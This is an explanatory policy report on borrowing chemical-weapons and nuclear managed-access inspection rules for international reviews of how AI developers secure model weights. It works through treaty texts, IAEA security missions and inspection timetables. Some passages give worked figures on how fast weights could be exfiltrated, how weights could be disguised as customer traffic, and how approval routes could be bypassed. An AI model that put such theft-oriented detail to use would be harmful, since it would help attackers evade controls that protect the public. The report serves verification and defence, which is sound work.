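# Managed access: using chemical weapons and nuclear inspection techniques to review security at AI developers

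## What managed access is and why it has been suggested for AI

Managed access is a way of letting foreign inspectors into a sensitive site without showing them everything in it. The inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors may see and do, room by room if necessary. The aim is to let the inspectors answer one question about compliance with a treaty while keeping unrelated secrets hidden. Diplomats wrote the procedure into two agreements in the 1990s, one on chemical weapons and one on nuclear material. Since 2024, researchers studying how states could check an agreement on AI have drawn on the inspections under both.

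### The two treaties and their inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. It dates from 1993, entered into force in 1997 and had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply. According to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the OPCW's main tools are assessing states' declarations, regularly inspecting the military and industrial sites they have declared, and carrying out challenge inspections on request.

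Any member of the Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. These challenge inspections are the reason the Convention needed managed access. A state that must open any building to foreign inspectors at a rival's request will want a way to protect sites that have nothing to do with chemicals, such as an aircraft plant or a cipher room.

No member has yet made such a demand. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that there were no requests between 1997 and July 2025. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, which covers five European governments' accusation against Russia, also describes the mechanism as never used. By March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom had made a formal request for clarification,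 a milder step under the same article of the Convention. The OPCW circulated Russia's reply to its Executive Council in *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation with Reference to NV/ODG-802/26* (2026). Such a request obtains an answer from the accused government but does not send inspectors to a site.

There are several explanations for why no state has requested a challenge inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), written by arms control researchers for Uppsala University, suggests that states hold back when a great power backs the suspected violator. The chemical weapons expert Marc-Michael Blum gave Meduza a more practical reason in the Navalny case, which was that an ordinary laboratory could have made the poison and its staff could have removed the traces before any inspector arrived. The OPCW says that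 the mechanism comes from a different political time and that members have preferred to request other kinds of mission, including those to Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In May 2025 thirteen inspectors practised complex scenarios, including challenge inspections, with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But inspections also depend on the member states, and 51 of them had not yet named the points of entry through which a team may enter the country. According to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, the Director-General told members in November 2026 that about a quarter of the year's budget remained unpaid and that she had asked all divisions to pause operational activities. Anyone who wants to borrow from the challenge inspection therefore has a detailed legal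 text and a set of exercises to draw on, but no case in which a determined team applied the text in a reluctant state.

Nuclear inspectors have more practice than chemical weapons inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put its workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities; the OPCW fields around 100 people. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a nuclear weapon in places that ordinary inspections did not reach. One result was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement between a state and the IAEA, whose model text dates from 1997. It gives IAEA inspectors complementary access, meaning visits beyond the ordinary inspections of declared nuclear material. Inspectors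 make these visits every year, and Article 7 of the protocol allows the state to ask for managed access during them.

### The bargain in Part X

The fullest description of managed access is in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Paragraphs 38 to 50 amount to a bargain between the inspectors and the host, meaning the inspected state and whoever runs the site (for AI, the developer).

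Within a set number of hours, the host must let the inspectors inside the boundary that the challenging state requested. Paragraph 41 requires the host to provide the "greatest degree of access", allowing for any constitutional rules on property and searches. The host and the inspectors can negotiate how far the team may go into a particular building and what it may do there. But the host has the right to take the measures it needs to protect national security, and to shield sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons.

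Without limits, this right would let a host avoid its duty to give access, so the drafters attached conditions. A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. It may not use the protections to conceal a violation. For each object, building, container or vehicle that the inspectors could not examine in full, the host must try to show that it plays no part in the suspected breach. Paragraph 50 gives examples of how the host can do this. It may lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a closed room from its entrance. For example, a host that wants to keep inspectors out of a radar laboratory might open the door long enough for one of them to see that there is no chemical equipment inside.

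The inspectors have obligations too. They may use only the methods they need to clarify the concern in the request. They may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to that concern, and they may not keep material they later find to be irrelevant. They must work in the least intrusive way that is still effective, starting with mild procedures and moving to stronger ones only as necessary. They must also consider any change to the inspection plan that the host proposes to protect its secrets. These rules all concern what this report calls collateral information, meaning whatever inspectors learn that they do not need to judge compliance.

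Under paragraph 48, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices and shroud (cover) displays, stores and equipment (including computers). It may log off computer systems and switch off devices that show data. It may limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. It may also use random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a given number or share of buildings to examine and the rest stay closed. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site. The two sides can also agree on measures that paragraph 48 doesn't list.

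It is uncertain how well this bargain would work in a serious dispute, mainly because the host is only required to make "every reasonable effort", which may not be enough. These paragraphs give inspectors no right to remove a cover; the host decides whether to remove part of it. If the host offers poor alternatives, the team can only record that its concern remains. Other governments then have to judge whether the refusal protects a legitimate secret or hides a weapon. No challenge inspection is on record, so there is no precedent for how much effort counts as reasonable.

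### Model weights and security reviews

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Finding the right values requires long and very expensive training on thousands of specialised chips. Copying the weights afterwards is easy, because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off.

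Countries other than the developer's own have reasons to care about such a theft. One is that the thief could misuse the model. Developers train their models to follow a written specification of how they should behave, but according to MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026, no defence yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting round it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.) A criminal group or a third government could steal a model from a company in one country and use it against another country, which would have had no say in how well the company guarded it.

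The second reason would apply if states agreed to monitor how the most capable models are used. Monitoring every copy is difficult, but MIRI thinks it may be feasible if developers can keep the weights safe from theft in a small number of data centres. The monitoring would not cover copies outside those data centres. Each state would therefore want to know that the others' developers are secure, and would have reason not to rely on their assurances.

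In a security review, inspectors check whether a developer has the security controls that it claims or that an agreement requires, and whether they work. A security control is a measure that prevents or detects theft or misuse, such as a limit on how much data may leave the network or a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. Much of what inspectors would want to see, such as where the weights are, how the network is laid out and who holds the keys, would also help a thief. No foreign inspectorate is publicly known to have carried out a review of this kind at an AI developer, under managed access or otherwise, so judgments about how well the chemical and nuclear techniques would work there rest on analysis and can't be checked against a known AI case.

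### Proposals for inspecting AI developers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to describing such a review. It examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training of AI models and unauthorised data centres. Three of the ten are on-site inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. In a data centre, inspectors would compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, look for tampering, check total computing power against a limit, and verify that the required security protocols are in place. At a developer, they would review code, compare the safeguards with what the developer had promised, and interview key staff, partly to hear their concerns about security.

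Wasil and colleagues also suggest challenge inspections like "those conducted by" the OPCW, though the OPCW has never conducted one. To protect trade secrets, they write, inspectors could receive enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to see what tasks the chips are performing. This is managed access, though they don't use the term. They write little about security itself. Their one line on data centres and few words on developers are not enough for an inspector to know which controls to test or what would count as a failure. They do expect hosts to cheat, and mention doctored logs, concealed code and the transfer of the work to an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer.

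MIRI also proposes security audits. Its March 2026 text, an informal account of a November 2024 report, describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, check them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. MIRI believes that states could start on this almost immediately with existing technology. However, the audit is part of a scheme for tracking chips, and it is unclear whether it would cover the protection of model weights, which could leak through a data centre's network even if every chip were accounted for.

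Scher and colleagues at the same institute drafted a much more ambitious agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to AI chips and would use challenge inspections, among other means, to find undeclared ones. No one could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) outside monitored facilities.

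Because of that last figure, an agreement about chips may need a check on weights as well. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to one byte per weight, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Someone who stole such a model could in principle run it for a small number of users on a cluster below the limit, which no inspector would visit. The ban on training would not prevent this, because the model is already trained.

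Andersson Sundén and colleagues started from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. In multilateral ones, an institution supplies the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. They therefore propose a new organisation for AI, modelled on the OPCW. It would rely first on remote monitoring, for example of electricity use and chip exports. It would send inspectors when monitoring showed something unusual, when a member asked, and on routine visits to the most important facilities. Because governments seldom accuse one another, unusual patterns of computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically. The proposal does not include checks on a developer's security, and an automatic trigger would do little to support them, because a company with careless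 guards and weak passwords uses no more computing power than a careful one.

Proponents of managed access acknowledge that the comparison with arms control fails in some respects. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge what a capability is for. An IAEA or OPCW inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company earns perhaps $500,000 to $3 million, so inspectorates would struggle to compete for the people best able to judge a developer's security, whom developers most want to hire. AI also changes within 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection protocols of 1997 still largely work.

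All four proposals describe agreements that do not yet exist. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will was lacking. In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues still wrote of a future treaty, and they set aside the question of whether relations between the United States and China would permit one. A developer can invite outside auditors or evaluators voluntarily, but it then decides who comes, what they may examine and what they may publish. A foreign government that doubts the result gains no right to send its own inspectors.

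## What inspectors must confirm and what the host must hide

Managed access is easiest when the host's secrets are unrelated to what the inspectors need to confirm. Suppose one state accuses another of making nerve agent in an aircraft plant. The inspectors need to know whether the plant has reaction vessels, stores of certain chemicals or contaminated drains. The host wants to hide the shape of a new wing. The host can cover the wing with a sheet, and the inspectors can still sample the drains.

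The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on separating what inspectors must confirm from what the host must hide. Paragraph 48, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, protects only what is "not related to chemical weapons". At the pre-inspection briefing, the host may point out equipment, documents and areas it considers both sensitive and irrelevant to the visit.

In a security review, inspectors must check the developer's defences, which are also what the developer most wants to hide. A network diagram can show inspectors that all outgoing data passes through one monitored gateway, but it also shows a thief which gateway to attack. A list of the staff who approve access to the weights is evidence of a two-person rule, but a thief could use it to choose whom to bribe.

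What inspectors must confirm and what the host must hide overlap only in part. A developer has many secrets unrelated to its security, such as its training methods, customer contracts and unreleased products, and covers and closed doors can protect these. Inspectors also do not need every detail of the defences. They can learn that a lock holds without learning the shape of its key, but to be sure that it holds, they may have to learn something about how it works.

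The inspectors' findings can be dangerous too. If they report that a developer puts no limit on outgoing data, every reader learns of a way to steal the weights that will work until the developer fixes the problem. A finding of nerve agent at a chemical plant is different, because publishing it does not make the plant easier to rob.

### What the existing treaties would let a developer hide

Negotiators could base managed access for AI developers on either the chemical or the nuclear text, but the two would produce opposite results. If they copied paragraph 48 of the chemical text and replaced "chemical weapons" with "the security of model weights", a developer could still protect its training methods. But that paragraph would give it no right to shield its networks, locks or guards, because these all relate to the security of the weights.

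The nuclear rules on managed access would allow the developer to hide too much. Article 7 of the model Additional Protocol lists "physical protection requirements" among the grounds on which a state can ask for managed access (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2026). In the nuclear industry, physical protection means the guards, fences, locks and alarms that prevent theft and sabotage. The protocol's preamble also obliges the IAEA to respect the physical protection rules in force at a site. A host can therefore restrict access to the same information that security reviewers would ask for.

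This does little to hinder nuclear inspectors. They are looking for undeclared nuclear material and activities, and under Article 7 a host's restrictions must not prevent them from obtaining credible assurance that there are none. They can usually get that assurance without knowing how the alarms work, whereas a security reviewer is there to examine the alarms.

The United States also kept the right to exclude the IAEA altogether from activities of "direct national security significance", and it alone decides which activities those are, according to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). States without nuclear weapons have no such right. A government that regards its leading AI developer as a national security asset might want the same exclusion, which would let it deny inspectors any access to that developer.

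Both treaties give inspectors considerable information about a site's layout. In a challenge inspection, site staff must provide a map or sketch, drawn to scale, that shows all the structures. Under the Additional Protocol, a state supplies a map of each nuclear site and declares the use of each building. An AI developer could probably accept the same rule for its buildings, since satellites photograph them anyway. It would have more reason to withhold a plan of its computer network, because satellite images don't show how the machines are connected or which of them hold the weights.

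### Why reassurance can expose a weakness

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that states need enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but the access that reassures the inspecting state may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement needs a level of access that shows the inspecting state enough without exposing more than the host can accept. Sometimes no such level exists, and two states that would both prefer a verified agreement end up without one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that this problem is worst when a state can't monitor its rival from outside and inspectors must enter places where permitted and prohibited work go on together.

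In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed the UN Special Commission's weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose how his security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could then use to attack his regime. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) cites this as a case where very sensitive information made the conflict between transparency and security severe. Those inspectors were looking for weapons, and anything they learned about his security would have been incidental, whereas a security review of an AI developer would examine the developer's protections directly.

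Harack and colleagues also consider how much irrelevant information an inspection picks up and how much the other side already knows. An inspection does the host no harm if it reveals nothing except compliance, or if foreign intelligence agencies have already learned everything it could reveal. An AI developer can't count on either condition. It does not know what foreign agencies have learned about its network, and it would be unwise to assume that they know everything. The inspecting state has the opposite problem, since it cannot learn from outside whether a single engineer can copy the weights unobserved.

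Daley would require monitoring methods to have a property he calls filterability, which means that the parties can separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else the method picks up. The host must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they should not have seen. Before anyone uses a method, a technical body would specify what the method can reveal and test how much leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data.

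Daley is writing about monitoring the computing power used to train AI models, and even there he says it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring the most advanced computing could achieve filterability against a hostile state. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he does not think it settles the question for a whole inspection system facing a state.

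Filtering what inspectors learn would probably be harder in a security review than in the monitoring Daley has in mind. A meter can add up computing operations without recording what they were for, and it could also add up outgoing data. But to judge whether a limit on outgoing data is effective, someone has to look for ways around it, and that person will then know any they find. An instrument that shows only a pass or a fail does not remove this difficulty, because someone must first check that a pass means the limit works.

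Repeated reviews leak more information. If a developer passes a test in March, fails it in June and passes again in July, the three one-word results together show that something went wrong in the spring and roughly how long the repair took. Daley points out that a host must also consider what future AI systems could infer from the data inspectors collect today.

Daley expects fear of espionage and doubt about compliance to reinforce each other. A host that fears inspectors will infer secrets from its data shares less of it, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the host's fear of espionage. Measurements cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for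 seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate. States that wanted assurance about each other's model weights would have to make a similar judgment.

### Foreign reviews of nuclear security

There are two arrangements under which foreigners already examine how well a country guards something dangerous. Both concern nuclear material.

The larger of them is the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, or IPPAS, which began in 1995. A state invites a team of foreign experts, who spend about two weeks studying its laws, visiting facilities and talking to officials and staff. They compare what they see with international guidance and recommend improvements. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) counted 63 missions in 40 countries, including 15 follow-up missions. By September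 2023 there had been 100 missions, and 60 states had hosted at least one, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, a booklet marking the hundredth mission.

The service reviews computer security. A mission to the United Kingdom in 2011 was the first to do so, and the IAEA added a full module on it in 2012. At a facility, the experts look at how managers organise computer security, who has access to which systems and how the network's defences are structured. Inspectors at an AI developer would need to look at much the same things.

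Rivals also take part in each other's reviews. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an eight-person team in Bangladesh included experts from Russia and the United States. The team reviewed information and computer security as well as guards and transport. Pakistani experts joined a 2026 mission to China, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors*.

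States accept these missions largely because they control them. A 2025 IAEA document states that responsibility for nuclear security within a State "rests entirely with that State". The IAEA sends a team only at a government's request. The host chooses which of the five modules the mission will cover, confirms the members of the team, and receives a confidential report about two months after the visit. The IAEA issues a press release, and follow-up is voluntary. *Making the IAEA IPPAS General and Sustainable* (Stanley Center, 2019) quotes the mission guidelines, which describe a mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit".

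The 112th mission shows how little outsiders learn. Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026) describes a seven-member team that spent 12 days in Pakistan and left on 9 October 2026. A former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator led the team, which included two IAEA staff and experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia. The IAEA announced that Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime" and that the team had made recommendations. The headline presented this as a clean bill of health for the country's nuclear weapons, although the only facility the team visited was a civilian power station that had shut down in 2021.

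IPPAS therefore shows that states will let foreign experts, including experts from rival powers, examine their defences, but not that they would let those experts report the results to the rivals. The mission protects the host by giving the detailed findings to no one else. Reviewers under an AI agreement would have to tell other governments something, or those governments would have no more assurance than before.

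A useful intermediate step is to publish findings without saying where they come from. The IAEA's 2023 booklet lists 100 good practices from the missions, edited to remove sensitive information about particular countries. Staff at one site promptly disable the badges of people who are on long trips or no longer under contract. Another site bases the depth of a person's background check on how much access they have. These descriptions give an intruder almost no help, but because they don't name the site, they also can't assure a foreign government that it is secure.

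The second arrangement gives the results to a foreign government. The United States has supplied nuclear material to many countries under agreements that require them to protect it, and American teams visit some of the sites to check. In its September 2011 report *U.S. Agencies Have Limited Ability to Account for, Monitor, and Evaluate the Security of U.S. Nuclear Material Overseas*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 55 of these visits from 1994 to 2010. The teams found that the countries met international security guidelines about half the time.

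That result is much less flattering than the public statements about IPPAS missions, and it suggests that foreign reviewers can find real faults. But the agreements gave the United States no specific right of access, so the teams went only where the host permitted. The agencies had not systematically visited the countries thought to hold the most dangerous quantities of material or returned promptly to sites that fell short. Because the visited sites were not a random sample, the figure of one half is weak evidence about the sites that no team saw.

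The two governments were also in a different position from AI rivals. The United States already knew what it had supplied, and a country that wanted more fuel had a reason to cooperate. A state that shared a trained model with an ally might have similar influence over how the ally guarded it, but China and the United States would have no such influence over each other's developers.

### How secure is secure enough?

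Inspectors can't confirm that weights are secure without knowing which attackers the developer needs to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a developer and proposes five levels of security. A developer at the first level can probably stop amateurs. The third level is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

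Developers have since adopted some controls of this kind. In May 2025 the American company Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its model Claude Opus 4. They included a requirement that two people approve access to the weights, a list of programs allowed to run on staff computers, and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said it designed them mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

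The governments with the strongest interest in reviewing a developer under an international agreement are likely to include those whose spies RAND's fifth level is meant to keep out. The developer therefore has more reason to fear inspectors when the agreement requires stronger defences. An agreement aimed at the third level would be easier to accept, because the reviewing governments could already attack with more skill and money than that level assumes. It would also provide less assurance, because it would not establish whether another state could steal the weights.

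Unlike a government hiding nerve agent, a developer under review has its own reasons to prevent theft. But security controls cost money and slow research, so the developer may be tempted to overstate its security or to tighten its controls just for the week of the visit. Its government might also keep an undeclared copy of the weights for its intelligence agencies. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that controls work between visits, and couldn't rely only on the developer's interest in preventing theft.

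### Five claims to check

Inspectors need narrower claims to check than "the weights are secure." Controls like those of RAND and Anthropic suggest five: that the host has declared all copies of the weights, that it limits outgoing data, that access requires two people, that the machines run approved software, and that staff with access have passed background checks. These are a minimum that inspectors could try to confirm. Even if all five were true, a thief might find another way in, for example by tampering with hardware before delivery.

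The calculations below use illustrative numbers for a fictional company, called the example developer. It has 12 buildings, 20,000 machines that can reach the weights and 400 staff accounts with access to them. The weights take up 2 terabytes.

| Claim | Least evidence that would confirm it | Collateral information it carries |
|---|---|---|
| All copies are declared | A list of copies, a protected record of every copying since training, and a test in which an unrecorded copying attempt fails | Which buildings and machines hold the weights, and when the developer moves them |
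| Outgoing data is limited | Total outgoing data at every exit over an agreed period, and a test transfer that the system stops | The number and position of the exits, and the volume of customer traffic |
| Access needs two people | On every route to the weights, a request that fails with one approval and succeeds with two | The routes themselves, including emergency ones, and who can approve |
| Machines run approved software | A signed report from each machine that matches an agreed list of programs | The versions in use, and therefore their known flaws |
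| Staff with access are vetted | A completed check of an agreed standard for the holder of every account | Names, roles and personal histories |

The evidence in the table is a judgment about what would be enough.

The claim that there are no undeclared copies is the hardest to confirm because, as Harack and colleagues explain, it is much harder to show that something doesn't exist than that it does. Inspectors usually start from a declaration and look for omissions and inconsistencies. It also helps if what they are checking is finite, because whatever the host has accounted for can't be somewhere else.

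Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material in the books with the amount on the shelves, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". This can reveal the theft of a kilogram of plutonium, because the shelves would hold a kilogram less than the books show. But someone can steal 2 terabytes of weights by copying them and leaving the original in place, so counting declared copies would not reveal the theft. There could also be many copies to count. If one running copy took up ten machines, the example developer could have 2,000 of them in use at once.

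Inspecting the 12 buildings would not rule out other copies either, since a disk holding the weights could be in a thirteenth building. The best evidence is therefore a record of every copy made that nobody can alter afterwards, together with a test showing that the machines block any copying that isn't recorded. But this record would show a thief where the copies are. The inspectors need to know that the record is complete, but they may not need to see the locations.

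Because model weights are large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting the rate of outgoing data. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can move 2 terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes. If the developer limits total outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same transfer takes 23 days, which gives its staff time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to half their size would need about 12 days.

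The limit on outgoing data must apply to the whole company. If each of 20,000 machines may send out 100 megabytes a day, a thief who controlled all of them could send out 2 terabytes in a day, enough to take the weights. Inspectors therefore need to check the total across all exits, not just the limit on one machine, and they must be confident that the host has shown them every exit.

A developer also has to send answers to its customers. If these answers totaled 200 gigabytes a day, a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers might remove them in ten days without exceeding the normal volume. Inspectors would want to know how the developer distinguishes disguised weights from real answers. The developer would be reluctant to explain, and would also have a commercial reason to hide its traffic volume.

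A two-person rule means that a thief needs two people to cooperate, or one person who controls two accounts, when any one of the 400 accounts might otherwise be enough to take the weights. How much the rule helps depends on how many people can approve requests. If any account holder can approve any other's request, 79,800 pairs of accounts might be enough. If only ten of the 400 can approve, and every request needs one of the ten, the number of pairs falls to 3,945. The inspectors could learn the number of approvers without learning their names.

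A demonstration at one terminal would not show that the approval system covers all access to the weights. The engineers who maintain the system may be able to switch it off, and there may be a faster procedure for emergencies. To know they have tested every route, inspectors would need a full list of routes, which is among the most useful documents a thief could have.

**Approved software.** Many modern machines contain a security chip that can measure the software the machine starts with and sign a report. Inspectors could compare these reports with an agreed list. They would need reports from nearly all the machines, because a thief might need only one that didn't comply, and 99.9 per cent compliance would still leave 20 such machines at the example developer.

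The match would show that the machines run what the developer approved, but not that the approved software is safe. It also depends on the chip being trustworthy. Harack and colleagues warn that a state which supplies chips to another may have secretly modified them, and an inspector might have similar doubts about a chip made by the host's own industry. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware to remove those doubts, and would learn more about it in the process.

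The simplest evidence that staff have been vetted would be two matching numbers, such as 400 accounts and 400 completed background checks. Sharing them would give away almost nothing the host needs to hide, but they would be weak evidence, because one person may hold several accounts, a check may be superficial, and some accounts may belong to people who have left. Inspectors would want to trace at least some accounts to real people and see what the checks involved.

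A leak of staff vetting records would do more harm than a leak of most of the other evidence. A developer can change a network address in an afternoon, but it can't easily replace 400 people whose names and debts a foreign intelligence service has learned. Governments also vet for different things. A check that establishes loyalty to the host's government does little to reassure a foreign state that fears that government may be careless, or that wants to know whether a criminal group could bribe an engineer. The two sides would have to agree on what a check must cover before inspectors could confirm that anyone had passed it.

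## Agreeing the boundary of the inspection

Each of the five claims concerns a particular set of machines, buildings and people. A developer could limit outgoing data on every system it shows to inspectors and leave its other systems unrestricted. The inspectors and the host therefore have to agree on what belongs to the site before they check anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules and time limits for reaching this kind of agreement.

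### The timetable

A state that wants a challenge inspection sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and the 41 states on its Executive Council. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. It is unlikely to do so. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada explains in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that stopping an inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all the council's members, so a state that abstains or stays away in effect supports the inspection.

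The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team lands. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) notes that the inspectors could already be travelling by then, which makes it hard to choose the right people and equipment. The table is based on Part X, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Its hours run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an international airport.

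| Hour | What must have happened by then | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General has told the host which site the team will inspect | 6, 10, 11 |
| 12 | The host has begun recording the vehicles that leave the site | 23 |
| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed an alternative | 14, 16 |
| 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, where the inspectors start their own exit monitoring | 14, 18, 19, 25 |
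| 108 | After up to 72 more hours without agreement, the alternative perimeter has become final, and the host has given access inside the requested one | 21, 39 |
| 192 | The inspection has ended after at most 84 hours, unless the host agreed to extend it | 57 |

The host can therefore have 120 hours (five days) between learning the location and opening the gate. The whole procedure can take eight and a half days. The procedure is faster at most sites that a state has already declared to the OPCW, because the declared perimeter normally serves as the final one. The host must bring the team to the site within 24 hours, and the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan can take at most three more, so the inspectors can be inside within 27 hours.

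Since no state has requested a challenge inspection, the best evidence on how the timetable would work comes from exercises and expert discussion. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) contains the proceedings of a workshop that the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies held in Washington in May 2002. The 28 experts, from eight countries, worked through a fictional case in which 30 inspectors visit a chemical complex of about 50 structures. The inspectors and the host settle the perimeter 28 hours after the first inspectors land, and the team reaches the area five hours later. The host then keeps the inspectors outside the fence until hour 108, saying that the Convention entitles it to.

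According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considered the 108 hours an absolute right, but this was controversial. Paragraph 39 requires access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the limit, which seems to support the department's critics. Hosts can legitimately use the time to find out who owns the site, obtain a suitable map and secure secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. A government with an AI developer to protect would probably claim all 108 hours for similar reasons.

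Once the inspectors are inside, the 84 hours run day and night. The workshop expected each inspector to spend eight hours of every 24 inspecting, eight on reports and support work, and eight resting. That leaves 28 hours of inspection per person, or 840 for a team of 30. At the example developer, the team would have two and a half minutes for each of the 20,000 machines. The actual time would be shorter because some inspectors have to watch the exits.

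A government may also miss its deadlines. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes a delay at the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which the OPCW had decided to inspect twice a year under a separate arrangement. Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds. It did not admit the inspectors until 25 February, more than five weeks after the first notice.

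### Where the line may run

The requesting state draws the requested perimeter on a map, as precisely as it can. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building. It may not cut through an existing security enclosure, such as a fenced compound, and must pass at least 10 metres outside any enclosure the state wants to include. If the line breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw it.

A host that objects to the requested perimeter can propose an alternative, but it must contain the whole of the requested area. Greengarden expects that Syria would have offered a much narrower perimeter at Barzah, which paragraph 17 does not allow. The alternative should also stay close to the original by meeting at least two of three conditions: the area is not significantly larger, the two perimeters are a short and uniform distance apart, or part of the requested perimeter is visible from the alternative.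 Even if the alternative becomes final, the host must give access within the area first requested.

According to Tucker, a host might want a larger perimeter for two reasons. The first is to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait, because they can take air and soil samples from a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. The second is to make the search harder, since a larger site has more places to hide things taken from the suspect buildings, and inspectors without precise intelligence may not know where to start. Inspectors can refuse the larger perimeter, but arguing over it uses up time, and if there is still no agreement after 72 hours at the site, the host's larger perimeter applies.

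These rules would work for an AI developer's own buildings, but less well for rented space. If the developer rents three floors of an office tower, a line 10 metres outside the building also encloses the other tenants' offices. A rented hall in a data centre may hold the machines of several companies. In the United States, the government needs a criminal warrant if the owners refuse access. Tucker notes that a site with three unwilling owners would require three warrants.

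### A boundary around everything that can reach the weights

Some of what matters to the security of the example developer's weights lies outside its 12 buildings. An engineer in an office abroad may be able to copy them, and some of the machines that run the model may be rented from a cloud company and housed in its data centres. A security review therefore needs a second, logical boundary around every system that can reach the weights, wherever it is. The Convention has no rules for drawing one, so the rest of this discussion is analysis.

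The inspectors and the host could start with the machines that store or run the weights and add every machine and account that can read from those machines. They would then add whatever can change those permissions or install software on the machines, because anyone who controls it can give themselves access. They would repeat this step until they found nothing new. At the example developer, the first steps produce 20,000 machines and 400 accounts. Later steps add the account holders' laptops, the system that installs updates on the laptops, and the people who run that system. At a company with loose controls, the boundary could enclose almost everything.

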